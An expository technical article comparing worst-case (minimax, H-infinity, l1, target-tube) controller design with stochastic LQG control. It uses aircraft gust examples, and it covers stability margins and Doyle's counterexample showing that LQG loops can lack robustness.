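# Controller design for worst-case disturbances: minimax and H-infinity methods compared with stochastic optimal control

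## The control problem and two ways to describe a disturbance

Control engineering is the design of controllers, which are devices or programs that adjust a system's inputs so that the system behaves as its operators want. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots are all controllers. Most controllers use feedback, meaning they measure what the system is doing and correct the input accordingly. Engineers need feedback because their models of the system are never exact, and because outside influences beyond their control, called disturbances, push the system off course. Examples of disturbances are a cold night that cools a heated room and a gust that pushes an aircraft.

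A designer has to describe the disturbance before calculating a good controller. Stochastic optimal control treats the disturbance as a random signal with known statistics and looks for the controller with the lowest average cost. Minimax control assumes only that the disturbance belongs to a given set, and looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over that set. The standard stochastic method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, matured in the 1960s, helped by heavy American and Soviet spending on space programmes. H-infinity control, a minimax method, followed in the 1980s. *Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) traces the shift to a 1981 paper by George Zames. The "H" in H-infinity, and in the H2 norm that LQG minimizes, stands for Hardy spaces, the families of functions on which these norms are defined.

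### An aircraft in gusts

United States law requires manufacturers of large airliners to use both descriptions of rough air. The airworthiness rule, *Gust and turbulence loads* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out two ways to calculate the loads that rough air puts on the structure. In the first, the engineer assumes a single gust that rises to a peak and dies away, with a reference speed of 56 feet per second at sea level. The engineer varies the distance over which the gust builds up, from 30 to 350 feet, to find the most damaging distance for each load of interest. This calculation does not use probability. In the second, the engineer assumes that the air is in continuous random motion. A fixed formula, the power spectrum, gives the share of that motion at each frequency, and the engineer calculates the resulting root-mean-square load. The rule concerns structural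 strength, not controller design, but an automatic system that changes how the aircraft responds belongs in the analysis.

Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, work through a small gust problem that shows the parts of a control problem. The plant is the system the controller acts on, as described by a mathematical model. Here it is an aircraft with six state variables. The state, x, is the set of numbers that summarizes everything about the plant's past that matters for its future. The controller acts on the plant through one input, u, which Lund University's *Aircraft dynamics with wind gust turbulence* identifies as the rudder position. It receives two measurements, y, the forward and aft accelerations. The disturbance, w, consists of the gusts and the sensor noise. Without a controller, turbulence excites two weakly damped oscillations, at about 1.6 and 21 radians per second.

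The remaining part is the error signal, z, which the designer chooses to include whatever should be kept small. Bernhardsson and Åström first minimize the average of the two squared accelerations plus 0.2u², where the last term penalizes rudder movement. This design does not damp the slow oscillation enough. They then keep the same aircraft and gusts and change only z, adding a penalty on the two states that carry the oscillation and raising the weight on u² to 1. The second controller sharply reduces the slow oscillation and uses the rudder much harder near the oscillation's frequency.

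In the notation of Doyle, Glover and Khargonekar (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, the whole arrangement fits into three equations, where ẋ is the rate of change of x:

ẋ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u

z = C₁x + D₁₂u

y = C₂x + D₂₁w

The capital letters are constant matrices, so the model is linear and does not change with time. Real aircraft are nonlinear and change with time, but the equations describe only small departures from steady flight. Skogestad and Postlethwaite report that, in long practical experience, linear controllers often perform well enough on nonlinear plants.

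### The closed-loop map from w to z

Engineers usually study linear systems through the Laplace transform, which turns differentiation into multiplication by a complex variable s. A differential equation becomes an algebraic one, and the ratio of transformed output to transformed input is the transfer function. If P₁₁, P₁₂, P₂₁ and P₂₂ are the plant's transfer functions from each input to each output, then

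z = P₁₁w + P₁₂u and y = P₂₁w + P₂₂u.

The controller closes the loop with u = Ky, where K is its own transfer function. Putting this into the second equation and solving for y gives y = (I − P₂₂K)⁻¹P₂₁w, where I is the identity matrix. The first equation then becomes z = Tw, with

T = P₁₁ + P₁₂K(I − P₂₂K)⁻¹P₂₁.

The closed-loop map T describes the full effect of the disturbance w on the error signal with the controller operating. The designer can change T only by choosing K. Both design methods also require K to stabilize the loop, meaning that when w is zero, the states of the plant and controller must return to zero from any starting point.

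Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the frequency response T(jω), which describes how much the closed loop amplifies and delays a sinusoidal disturbance of frequency ω. In Skogestad and Postlethwaite's model of a room, before a controller is added, the heater runs at constant power and the transfer function from outdoor to indoor temperature is 1/(1000s + 1), with time in seconds. The gain at frequency ω is therefore 1/√(1 + (1000ω)²). An outdoor temperature swing with a period of one day reaches the room at 99.7 per cent of its size, and one with a period of ten minutes at less than 10 per cent.

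When w and z have several components, the gain at a given frequency also depends on how the disturbance divides among its components. The largest gain over all such divisions is the largest singular value of the matrix T(jω), written σ̄(T(jω)).

### White noise and signal energy

White noise is the standard random disturbance. Its values at two different instants are uncorrelated however close the instants are, and its power spreads evenly over all frequencies. Unit white noise satisfies

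E[w(t)w(τ)ᵀ] = I δ(t − τ),

where E denotes expected value and δ is the Dirac delta, a spike of unit area at zero. Mitter (1996), in *Filtering and Stochastic Control*, describes white noise as the formal derivative of Brownian motion. The word "formal" is necessary, because the jagged path of a Brownian motion has no slope in the ordinary sense. White noise also has infinite variance, since it carries equal power at every frequency without end.

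No physical signal is truly white, but the idealization is useful because it is unrealistic only for very fast disturbances, to which a plant responds little. A designer who knows that the real disturbance is mostly slow can pass white noise through a filter and treat the filter as part of the plant. Aouf, Boulet and Botez (2000), in *H2 and H∞-optimal gust load alleviation for a flexible aircraft*, used the Dryden spectrum, a standard formula for turbulence, to design H2 and H∞ controllers for a model of the B-52 bomber.

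The worst-case description needs a measure of size instead of a probability. H-infinity control uses the energy of a signal,

‖w‖₂² = ∫ |w(t)|² dt,

with the integral over all time from the start. The square root, ‖w‖₂, is the energy norm. "Energy" is only a name here, and the units need not be joules. A gust of 10 metres per second that lasts 2 seconds has an energy of 200 on this measure, and so has a breeze of 1 metre per second that lasts 200 seconds. A bound on energy alone therefore admits both. It excludes a steady wind that never stops, and it excludes white noise, since both have infinite energy.

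### The H2 and H-infinity norms

Each description of w leads to its own way of measuring T by a single number. For white noise the number is the H2 norm:

‖T‖₂ = [ (1/2π) ∫ trace( T(jω)ᴴT(jω) ) dω ]^½

The integral runs over all frequencies, ᴴ marks the conjugate transpose, and the trace adds up the squared gains from every component of w to every component of z. Bernhardsson and Åström show in three lines why this measures the response to noise. Unit white noise has the same power at every frequency, so the power of z at frequency ω is just the sum of squared gains there. Adding up over frequencies gives the total power, and hence

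‖T‖₂² = E[zᵀz]

once the loop has settled. The H2 norm is the root-mean-square size of z.

Textbooks call this an average over frequencies, which conveys the right idea because every frequency contributes, and none dominates unless the gain there is high over an appreciable band. Strictly, the formula is a sum, because the frequency axis is infinite and has no finite length to divide by. If some of w passes straight through to z, the sum diverges. ISAE-SUPAERO's *Demo on the interpretation of the norm of linear systems* explains this in terms of noise, saying that the infinite variance of w then reaches z intact.

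The H2 norm also has an interpretation that doesn't involve probability. ‖T‖₂² is the total energy of the error signals produced by applying a unit impulse to each component of w in turn, letting the loop settle each time. A controller that minimizes the H2 norm therefore also minimizes the total error energy from this fully known set of disturbances.

For disturbances of finite energy the measure is the H-infinity norm:

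‖T‖∞ = sup σ̄(T(jω)) over all ω = sup ‖z‖₂/‖w‖₂ over all w ≠ 0

Here "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. The middle expression is the peak of the frequency response, and the last is the largest ratio of error to disturbance. The two are equal because Parseval's theorem lets one compute a signal's energy frequency by frequency. The component at each frequency grows by no more than the peak gain, so the whole signal doesn't either. A long enough burst of a sinusoid at the peak frequency, divided among the input components in the worst way, brings the ratio as close to the peak gain as one likes. This is why MathWorks' *Interpretation of H2 and H-Infinity Norms* describes ratios "arbitrarily close" to the norm. Skogestad and Postlethwaite add that the same number is the largest ratio of root-mean-square values for signals that persist. The H-infinity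 norm therefore also limits the effect of a steady wind, which has infinite energy.

Two systems with the same H-infinity norm can have H2 norms that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Skogestad and Postlethwaite compare the systems 1/(εs + 1) and εs/(s² + εs + 1) for small ε. When ε = 0.01, the first system passes nearly everything slower than 100 radians per second and has an H2 norm of about 7.1. The second responds only in a narrow band around 1 radian per second and has an H2 norm of about 0.07, so its output under broadband noise is about a hundred times smaller. Both systems have an H-infinity norm of exactly 1, however, and the second does not attenuate a vibration at exactly 1 radian per second.

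### LQR, the Kalman filter and LQG

LQG control combines a method for choosing the input with a method for estimating the state. The first is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. Suppose that the controller can measure the whole state, that no disturbance acts, and that the plant starts away from zero. LQR is the control law that minimizes

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

over all future time. The designer picks the matrices Q and R, which set the price of a deviation in the state against the price of control effort. The best law turns out to be very simple: u = −K_r x, with a constant matrix K_r that comes from a Riccati equation, a quadratic matrix equation that software solves routinely. Bernhardsson and Åström give a one-line case. The plant ẋ = x + u runs away when left alone. If effort is nearly the only thing that costs, the best stabilizing law is u = −2x, which turns ẋ = x into ẋ = −x. The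 runaway rate becomes a decay rate of the same size.

Adding white noise to the state equation raises the cost but does not change K_r, because the present state contains no information about future white noise that the controller could use.

Most controllers cannot measure the whole state. The Kalman filter estimates it by running a copy of the plant model alongside the plant and correcting the copy with each new measurement. Write the measurement as y = Cx plus sensor noise, and B for the matrix through which u acts. The estimate x̂ then follows

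dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + K_f (y − Cx̂).

The term in brackets is the difference between the actual measurement and the model's prediction. The gain K_f minimizes the mean squared estimation error and depends on the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. K_f is small when the sensor is noisy, so the estimate follows the model, and large when the sensor is good and the ride is rough. The designer computes K_f from a second Riccati equation and, as Mitter points out, can do so in advance because K_f does not depend on the measurements.

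The LQG controller feeds the estimate into the regulator: u = −K_r x̂. It is not obvious that this is optimal. One could imagine that a controller with a poor estimate should act more cautiously, or should wiggle the input in order to learn more. The separation theorem, for which Mitter credits the definitive treatment to Murray Wonham, rules this out for LQG problems. Write the state as x = x̂ + x̃, where x̃ is the estimation error. The Kalman filter leaves x̃ uncorrelated with x̂, so the expected cost of the state splits into two terms:

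E[xᵀQx] = E[x̂ᵀQx̂] + trace(QP),

where P is the covariance of the estimation error. No choice of u affects P, so the second term is a fixed charge for imperfect knowledge. What remains is the regulator problem with x̂ in place of x, and its solution is already known. The designer can therefore compute K_r without any noise statistics and K_f without Q or R. Mitter stresses that the result depends on the linear dynamics and the quadratic cost.

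It also depends on what LQG takes for granted about the noise:

- The disturbance on the state and the noise in the sensors simply add to the linear equations: ẋ = Ax + Bu + w_d and y = Cx + w_n.
- Both have mean zero. A constant crosswind violates this unless the designer includes it in the model as an extra state.
- Both are white.
- The designer knows their intensities, W and V, which do not change over time. Every measurement contains some noise.
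- They are uncorrelated with each other. Bernhardsson and Åström relax this and allow a correlation, as long as the designer knows it.
- They are Gaussian.

LQG depends less on the Gaussian assumption than its name suggests. Without it, the same controller still has the lowest expected cost of any linear controller, though a nonlinear one might do better. The assumptions that the noise is white and that its intensities are known matter more, because K_f is computed directly from them. LQG also assumes that the matrices A, B and C are exactly right.

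### The two design problems

LQG fits the general scheme once the designer scales the signals. Let z consist of Q^½x and R^½u, and write w_d and w_n as W^½ and V^½ times unit white noise. The LQG cost then equals ‖T‖₂², and both design problems concern the same map T from w to z:

| | H2 control (LQG) | H-infinity control |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about w | Unit white noise | Any signal of finite energy |
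| Number that K should make small | The expectation E[zᵀz] | The supremum of ‖z‖₂/‖w‖₂ |
| Norm | ‖T‖₂ | ‖T‖∞ |
| On a plot of gain against frequency | Area under the squared gain | Height of the highest peak |

According to Doyle and colleagues, the H2 norm is appropriate when the outside signals are fixed or have a fixed power spectrum, and the H-infinity norm is appropriate when they can be any signals up to a certain energy. Because the system is linear, doubling every disturbance doubles every error, so the energy limit doesn't affect which controller is best.

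The H2 problem has a single best controller, which a designer can compute directly. Finding the exact H-infinity optimum is harder, so designers usually fix a number γ, look for a controller with ‖T‖∞ < γ, and lower γ until none exists.

### The running example

The smallest system that shows the difference between the methods has one state:

ẋ = u + w, z = (x, u), u = −kx, with k > 0.

Here x can represent an aircraft's height in metres above its assigned altitude, u the climb rate that the autopilot commands, and w the vertical speed of the surrounding air, with u and w in metres per second. This simplified model assumes that the aircraft responds to its autopilot instantly. The error signal contains the height error and the control effort, weighted equally. The controller measures x without noise, so it needs no Kalman filter, and the designer has only to choose the gain k.

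Substituting the control law gives ẋ = −kx + w. The Laplace transform, starting from x = 0, turns this into sx = −kx + w, so x = w/(s + k) and u = −kw/(s + k). The closed-loop map is therefore

T(s) = (1, −k)/(s + k),

a column with two entries, one for each component of z. The absence of sensor noise matters here. If white noise n corrupted the measurement, the law u = −k(x + n) would pass it straight into the control signal, and the H2 norm would be infinite for every k.

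At frequency ω the gain from w to x is 1/√(ω² + k²), and the gain from w to u is k/√(ω² + k²). In a steady updraft of 2 metres per second, an autopilot with k = 0.5 settles 4 metres too high and one with k = 2 settles 1 metre too high. Both then command a descent of 2 metres per second, which is the rate needed to cancel the updraft. When the air fluctuates much faster than k, the height error is close to w/ω regardless of k, so raising k barely improves accuracy but increases the control effort proportionally.

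## Designing against a set of disturbances

LQG requires the spectrum and intensity of every noise, but often nobody has measured them. Engineers tend to know a limit instead, such as the maximum vertical speed of the air at some altitude. The argument from unknown disturbances is that they should design for the limit they know rather than invent a distribution.

### Guaranteed performance and target tubes

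Control theorists worked on this idea well before H-infinity control existed. Hans Witsenhausen took it up at MIT in *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems* (1966). In *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* (1968), he considered a linear plant whose input and disturbance are both bounded. The controller receives the state only at fixed sampling times, and the cost depends on the final state. Witsenhausen called a control law's maximum cost over all allowed disturbances its guaranteed performance, and he looked for the law that minimizes it.

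Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, replaced the cost function with a yes-or-no requirement. The designer chooses a region for each time step, and the state must be inside that step's region every time. This sequence of regions is called the target tube. Bertsekas and Rhodes asked from which starting states a controller can guarantee that the state stays in the tube for all disturbances within their bounds.

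The designer works backwards from the last step. The controller acts before it knows the disturbance, so it has to aim for a smaller region, called the effective target set, from which no allowed disturbance can push the state out of the target. The updated target set contains every state from which some permitted input reaches the effective set. The state must also lie inside the tube, the sequence of sets that specifies which states are allowed at each time, so the designer keeps only the part of the updated set that is in the tube at that earlier time. That part becomes the target for the step before.

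The running example shows how the calculation goes. Let the autopilot issue one command per second, and let the air's vertical speed also stay constant within each second. The height error then follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Suppose the air moves at no more than 1 metre per second, the aircraft must stay within 2 metres of its assigned altitude, and the autopilot can command at most 0.5 metres per second.

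- In the last second, the aircraft must finish between −2 and 2. The autopilot therefore has to bring x + u between −1 and 1, which it can do if x starts between −1.5 and 1.5.
- In the second before, the aircraft must finish between −1.5 and 1.5. The autopilot has to bring x + u between −0.5 and 0.5, which it can do if x starts between −1 and 1.
- One second earlier still, x + u has to be exactly 0, so x must start between −0.5 and 0.5.
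- For a fourth second, the effective target set is empty.

This autopilot can guarantee the altitude for three seconds but not for four. If it could command 2 metres per second, it could reach the range from −1 to 1 from anywhere between −3 and 3, which is wider than the tube. The target for the earlier step would then be the whole tube again, so the calculation would repeat without change and the guarantee would last forever. Any command limit of at least 1 metre per second is enough for a permanent guarantee.

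The designer can compute all these sets in advance. During operation, the controller only has to find an input that takes the state into the next effective set. For plants with many states the exact sets can be very hard to describe, so Bertsekas and Rhodes gave a method that approximates them with ellipsoids inside them. The method gives a linear control law and keeps the guarantee, but it may exclude some starting states that are safe.

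When measurements are noisy, the controller can only compute a set that is certain to contain the state. Bertsekas and Rhodes used an ellipsoid for this set and updated it with formulas that have the same form as a modified Kalman filter. They assumed that the designer can separate estimation from control. This separation is a theorem in LQG but only a simplification here, so their conditions are sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. In a later paper, *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (1973), they looked for summaries of past measurements that would serve the same purpose as a sufficient statistic in stochastic control.

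### From one spectrum to a class of signals

In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) made a similar argument about frequencies, criticizing what he called Wiener-Hopf-Kalman design, the family of methods that includes LQG. These methods minimize a quadratic measure of the response to one disturbance with a known power spectrum, or to one random process with known covariance. Zames argued that in many practical problems the designer knows only that the spectrum belongs to some set. In audio design, for instance, the disturbance is often one of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz, rather than one signal that fills the whole band. An amplifier with a low average error over the band may still distort a particular note badly.

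Zames described such sets with a filter W. The set contains every disturbance whose magnitude at each frequency ω is at most |W(jω)|, and Zames noted that engineers often have their information in this form. Sensitivity is then an induced norm, which is the largest ratio of output size to input size. The H-infinity norm is one example. Minimizing an induced norm is a minimax problem.

Zames had another reason for choosing an induced norm, which is that it obeys the inequality

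‖PQ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖Q‖

for any two systems P and Q connected in series. Quadratic norms do not. Take two copies in series of the earlier narrow-band system with ε = 0.01, whose H2 norm is about 0.07. Together they have an H2 norm of 0.05, ten times the product of the separate norms. In the H-infinity norm a single copy and the pair both measure 1, exactly as the inequality allows. This mattered to Zames because errors in the plant model travel round a feedback loop as products of transfer functions.

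Zames conceded that minimax methods do not necessarily represent uncertainty more faithfully than quadratic ones, and that a set may be a cruder description than a probability distribution. The advantage of sets is that they are usually easier to handle in feedback problems. The case for H-infinity control in its founding paper therefore rests partly on mathematical convenience, as well as on the argument from unknown disturbances.

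The paper also explains why unknown disturbances call for feedback. Suppose the set contains −d whenever it contains d, as most sets of this kind do. An input fixed in advance that cancels part of d will add to −d, so only a controller that measures the output can reduce the worst case. Zames and Francis (1983), in *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, later worked out the case of one input and one output in detail and extended the results to unstable plants.

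### Energy, amplitude and spectrum

What a worst-case guarantee means depends on the set. Three kinds of set are common:

| Limit on w | Worst disturbance for a linear loop | Design methods |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | A long burst of a sinusoid at the frequency of highest gain | H-infinity control |
| Amplitude at every instant | A signal that switches between its two limits, in step with the sign of the loop's impulse response | ℓ1 control, reachable sets, tube-based predictive control |
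| Spectrum of a random noise | Noise with as much power as the limits allow where the gain is high | Minimax LQG |

Amplitude limits are probably the closest to what engineers know about a plant. An energy limit allows a disturbance to be enormous for a very short time, which real air or a real motor cannot be. In discrete time, let h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on be the response of z to a unit pulse in w. Each value of z is then a sum of past disturbances weighted by these numbers. If |w| never exceeds 1, the largest possible value of |z| is

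|h(0)| + |h(1)| + |h(2)| + …

This sum is the ℓ1 norm, and ℓ1 control minimizes it. Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh (1991), in *State Feedback l1-Optimal Controllers can be Dynamic*, credit the solution to Dahleh and Pearson. With a single error signal, the design becomes a linear program that is easy to solve by computer, but the controller can be complicated. When the controller measures the whole state, H2 and H-infinity designs need only a constant gain. Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh showed that the best ℓ1 controller may still need memory, and that its order has no upper limit. One of their small example plants needs a controller of order nine.

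In the running example, the amplitude bound takes one line to derive. Let |w| ≤ 1 and x(0) = 0, with the control law u = −kx acting continuously again. The solution of ẋ = −kx + w is

x(t) = ∫ e^(−k(t−s)) w(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

Since |w| ≤ 1, the size of x(t) is at most the integral of the exponential alone, which is (1 − e^(−kt))/k. Therefore

|x(t)| ≤ 1/k at all times.

A steady updraft of 1 metre per second brings x arbitrarily close to 1/k, so the bound cannot be any tighter. With k = 0.5 the autopilot is guaranteed to keep the altitude within 2 metres of its target, and with k = 2 within half a metre. The command never exceeds 1 metre per second for any k, so a higher gain does not increase the peak effort. This holds only because the model has no sensor noise and the aircraft responds instantly.

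We can find the same bound without solving the equation. At x = 1/k the height error changes at the rate −1 + w, which is never positive, so x cannot rise any further. Likewise, x cannot fall below −1/k. The interval from −1/k to 1/k is therefore an invariant set: a state that starts inside it stays inside. Lu and Doyle, in *Attenuation of Persistent L∞-Bounded Disturbances for Nonlinear Systems*, use this idea for nonlinear plants, where no impulse response is available. They construct an invariant set such that keeping the state inside it is equivalent to rejecting the disturbance.

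The largest energy gain from w to x in this example is also 1/k, because a steady wind is the worst case for both energy and amplitude. The two measures differ when the impulse response changes sign. In the narrow-band system, a sinusoid of amplitude 1 produces an output of amplitude at most 1. A square wave that switches between 1 and −1 at the resonant frequency drives the output to about 1.27, even though the system's H-infinity norm is 1.

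Today's tube-based predictive control builds on the same calculation. A predictive controller plans its inputs over the next stretch of time by solving an optimization problem, applies the first of them, and then plans again. The tube-based version plans for a model of the plant with no disturbance, and a simple feedback law keeps the real plant close to the plan. If the feedback law in the running example is −k times the deviation from the plan, the deviation obeys ẋ = −kx + w and stays below 1/k. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of its altitude and can climb or descend at no more than 3 metres per second. With k = 2, the deviation stays below half a metre and the feedback needs at most 1 metre per second, so the planner keeps its path within 9.5 metres and its planned climb or descent rate within 2 metres per second. The real aircraft then respects both limits for any disturbance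 with |w| ≤ 1.

Limits on a spectrum lie between the stochastic and worst-case descriptions. The disturbance is still random, and the designer still averages, but the spectrum may be any member of a class. Noise with spectrum S(ω) gives the error signal a power of

(1/2π) ∫ |T(jω)|² S(ω) dω

when w has a single component. If S is known to be 1 at every frequency, this is the squared H2 norm. If S can be any spectrum with a total power of 1, the worst choice concentrates the power at the peak of |T|, and the result is the squared H-infinity norm. A class with upper and lower limits on S gives something in between. In the running example the gain is highest at zero frequency for every k, so the least favourable spectrum has as much slow air movement as the limits permit.

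*Minimax state estimation for linear stochastic systems with noise uncertainty* (Poor and Looze, 1981) solved the estimation half of this problem. *Minimax Control of Linear Stochastic Systems with Noise Uncertainty* (Looze, Poor and colleagues, 1983) addressed control and proved that the problem has saddle points under general conditions. A saddle point is a pair of a controller and a noise spectrum, where the controller is the best for that spectrum and the spectrum is the worst for that controller. The designer can therefore look for the least favourable noise and design for it as if it were known.

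The separation theorem holds only in part. Poor (1981), in *Annual Progress Report*, describes the case where the noises are white but the correlation between their components is uncertain. The designer can still choose the regulator without reference to the estimator, but the best estimator for control can differ from the best one for estimation alone. Scherer (2002), in *Robust H2-Controller Design Under Structured Noise-Uncertainty*, later made the calculations more practical by using linear matrix inequalities, a type of convex problem with efficient solvers, to handle several upper and lower limits on the spectrum over different frequency bands.

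### Nature is not an opponent

The obvious objection to minimax design is that it prepares for the worst disturbance in the set, which may almost never happen. A player in a game has reason to expect the opponent's most damaging move, but gusts are not chosen to do damage. Minimax design also ignores whatever the engineer knows about likelihood. Suppose the air usually stays below 1 metre per second but reaches 3 metres per second once in ten years. To cover the rare case, the designer has to set the limit at 3 metres per second. With k = 2, the guaranteed band grows from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The tube-based planner would have to reserve its entire climb rate of 3 metres per second on every flight, leaving none for planning.

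Salmon (1967), in *Minimax Controller Design*, already described excessive pessimism as a common criticism of minimax design and gave an example. The unknown in it is a constant in the plant rather than a disturbance, but the same logic applies. The damping coefficient v of a simple moving object lies between 0 and 2, and the controller with the lowest worst-case cost is the one that is optimal for v = 2. If v is 0, this controller has a cost of 2.65, which is 53 per cent more than the 1.73 achieved by a controller designed for v = 0. Salmon found another controller whose cost is at most 1.9 per cent above the best possible for every v, so the minimax controller's cost at v = 2 is less than 2 per cent lower than this alternative's.

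Salmon obtained the better controller by minimizing the largest gap between the cost and the best achievable cost, instead of the largest cost itself. This is still a worst-case criterion, so the example is evidence against one choice of cost more than against worst-case design. Salmon also noted that the worst performance sometimes matters most, and that the expected value is suitable when the probabilities are known and the designer cares about the average over many similar systems.

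Defenders of minimax control do not have to believe that nature is hostile. Bertsekas and Rhodes describe nature as an "active adversary" that chooses each disturbance after seeing the controller's move because they want a result that holds for every disturbance in the set, and imagining an opponent is a convenient way to check them all. The guarantee is equally true if the disturbances are accidental. However, the objection that nature is not hostile does show that the guarantee may not be worth what the designer gives up to get it.

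Some disturbances come from an opponent. Bertsekas and Rhodes apply their method to pursuit and evasion, where the pursuer's movements take the place of the disturbance. The evader can guarantee escape from some starting positions, and the pursuer can guarantee capture from others. Usually there is a region in between where neither can guarantee its outcome, because the result depends on who has to commit first. Poor's report mentions a communication channel with an intelligent jammer, for which Tamer Başar worked out the minimax strategies of both sides. Past frequencies are a poor guide in such cases because the opponent can change tactics in response to the design.

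In other cases there is no opponent and no usable probability distribution. Bertsekas and Rhodes suggest set-based design when limits on the disturbances are easier to obtain than probabilities, or when the system must meet a tolerance with certainty. Their examples include chemical processes that must avoid a critical region, and spacecraft re-entry. If a spacecraft re-enters only once, good average performance over many hypothetical flights is of little benefit.

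Designing for the wrong distribution can also do more harm than designing for a cautious set. Kassam and Poor (1984), in *Robust Techniques for Signal Processing*, review evidence from the related problem of detecting a signal in noise. The best detector for Gaussian noise weights each measurement in proportion to its size. If the true noise produces large values more often than a Gaussian would, one extreme measurement can outweigh all the others, and the detector may perform very badly. Minimax detectors cap the weight, so they perform slightly worse when the noise is Gaussian but much better when it isn't. Kassam and Poor report that this pattern is usual in signal processing, at least when the class of possible noises is fairly small. When the class is so large that the guaranteed performance would be unacceptable, they recommend adaptive methods, which learn about the noise during operation,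 if there is enough time and data.

The choice of disturbance set is a substantial assumption. In *Every stabilizing controller is l1- and H-optimal*, Deodhare and Vidyasagar (1991) proved that, for a given plant, any controller that stabilizes the loop is the optimal worst-case controller for some class of disturbances. A designer who reports that a controller is minimax-optimal has therefore said very little without explaining why the real disturbances should belong to that class.

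## Model error and the missing stability margins of LQG

An error in the plant model can make a stable linear loop unstable, whereas an outside disturbance can only push it off course. This is because the effect of a model error depends on what the controller does. If an aircraft climbs 10 per cent faster than its autopilot commands, the discrepancy grows with the command, and the autopilot then reacts to the discrepancy. LQG does not account for such errors, and in the 1970s control theorists found that even very small ones can make some LQG loops unstable.

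### Gain and phase margins

If we cut a feedback loop at the plant input and feed in a sinusoid of frequency ω, the sinusoid passes through the plant and the controller and returns to the cut multiplied by −L(jω), where L is the loop gain. The minus sign is there because feedback normally opposes the original signal. If L(jω) = −1 at some frequency, the sinusoid returns exactly as it left, so the closed loop can keep oscillating with no input. The Nyquist plot is the curve that L(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω varies. A gradual change in the plant can destabilize a stable loop only by moving this curve across the point −1.

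Stability margins measure how much the plant can differ from its model before the closed loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's gain can differ from the model's while the loop stays stable. The phase margin is the smallest phase shift, applied at all frequencies, that makes the loop unstable. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote American military specifications that required such margins in flight control systems. The margins had to cover errors in the model, changes in the environment, manufacturing tolerances, wear, and mistakes in maintenance.

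In the running example, the loop gain is L(s) = k/s. If the aircraft's true climb rate is m times the commanded one, then ẋ = −mkx + w, which is stable for every positive m. The phase of k/s is −90 degrees at every frequency, so the phase margin is 90 degrees.

Despite these excellent margins, not every k is safe. If the aircraft responds τ seconds late, the delay adds a phase lag of ωτ radians. L has magnitude 1 at ω = k, so a delay of π/(2k) uses up the whole phase margin. The loop tolerates 3.1 seconds of delay with k = 0.5, but only 0.79 seconds with k = 2.

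### What LQR guarantees

For a plant with one input, the loop gain of an LQR is L(s) = K_r(sI − A)⁻¹B. The Riccati equation that determines K_r implies that

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + (1/R) ‖Q^½(jωI − A)⁻¹B‖².

The last term cannot be negative, so |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency. This is Kalman's inequality, and it means the Nyquist plot never enters the circle of radius 1 around the point −1. Molander and Willems point out in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws* that the classical margins follow directly.

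- If the plant's gain changes by a factor m, the loop reaches the edge of instability when mL = −1, so L = −1/m. For every m greater than ½ this point lies inside the forbidden circle. The true gain can therefore be anything from half the modelled value upwards.
- A pure phase shift can bring L to −1 only from a point where |L| = 1. On the unit circle, the points at a distance of at least 1 from −1 are those at least 60 degrees away from it. The phase margin is therefore at least 60 degrees.

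LQR gives these margins for every single-input plant and every choice of Q and R. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that the gain margin also holds for plants with several inputs whose gains all change at once. Safonov and Athans extended the result to the phase margin a year later. With several inputs, R has to be diagonal. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with a non-diagonal R whose gain margin can be arbitrarily small.

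The guarantee also holds only in continuous time. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, describe a two-state plant under discrete-time LQR that tolerates a relative increase in gain of less than 2√R, where R is the penalty on control effort. When the penalty is very small, say R = 0.0001, a 2 per cent increase in gain is enough to destabilize the loop.

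### Doyle's counterexample

LQR has to measure the whole state, whereas LQG uses a Kalman filter's estimate of it. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) used a plant with only two states to show that LQG has no guaranteed stability margins, even though the Kalman filter has robustness properties that mirror those of LQR.

The plant matrices are A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), B = (0, 1)ᵀ and C = (1, 0). Written out, the plant is

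ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w_d

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w_d

y = x₁ + w_n.

The same white noise w_d, of intensity σ, enters both states, and the sensor noise w_n has intensity 1. The controller minimizes the expected value of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The two Riccati equations have simple solutions: the regulator gain is K_r = f(1, 1) and the filter gain is K_f = d(1, 1)ᵀ, with

d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Now let the true plant respond to mu instead of u, while the Kalman filter continues to assume that m = 1. The closed loop has four states, two in the plant and two in the filter, so its characteristic polynomial is of fourth degree. The loop is stable only if every coefficient of this polynomial is positive. Just two of them depend on m:

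- the coefficient of s, which is d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df
- the constant term, which is 1 + (1 − m)df.

The constant term is positive only if

m < 1 + 1/(df).

The coefficient of s is positive only if m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). As q and σ grow, so do d and f, and both limits approach 1. With q = σ = 10,000, df is about 10,400, so a plant gain 0.01 per cent above the modelled value makes the loop unstable. The Nyquist plot shows the same weakness at zero frequency, where L equals −df/(1 + df), only 1/(1 + df) from the point −1.

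In Doyle's example, raising q or σ makes the loop more sensitive to errors, although designers at the time often raised them to get the opposite effect.

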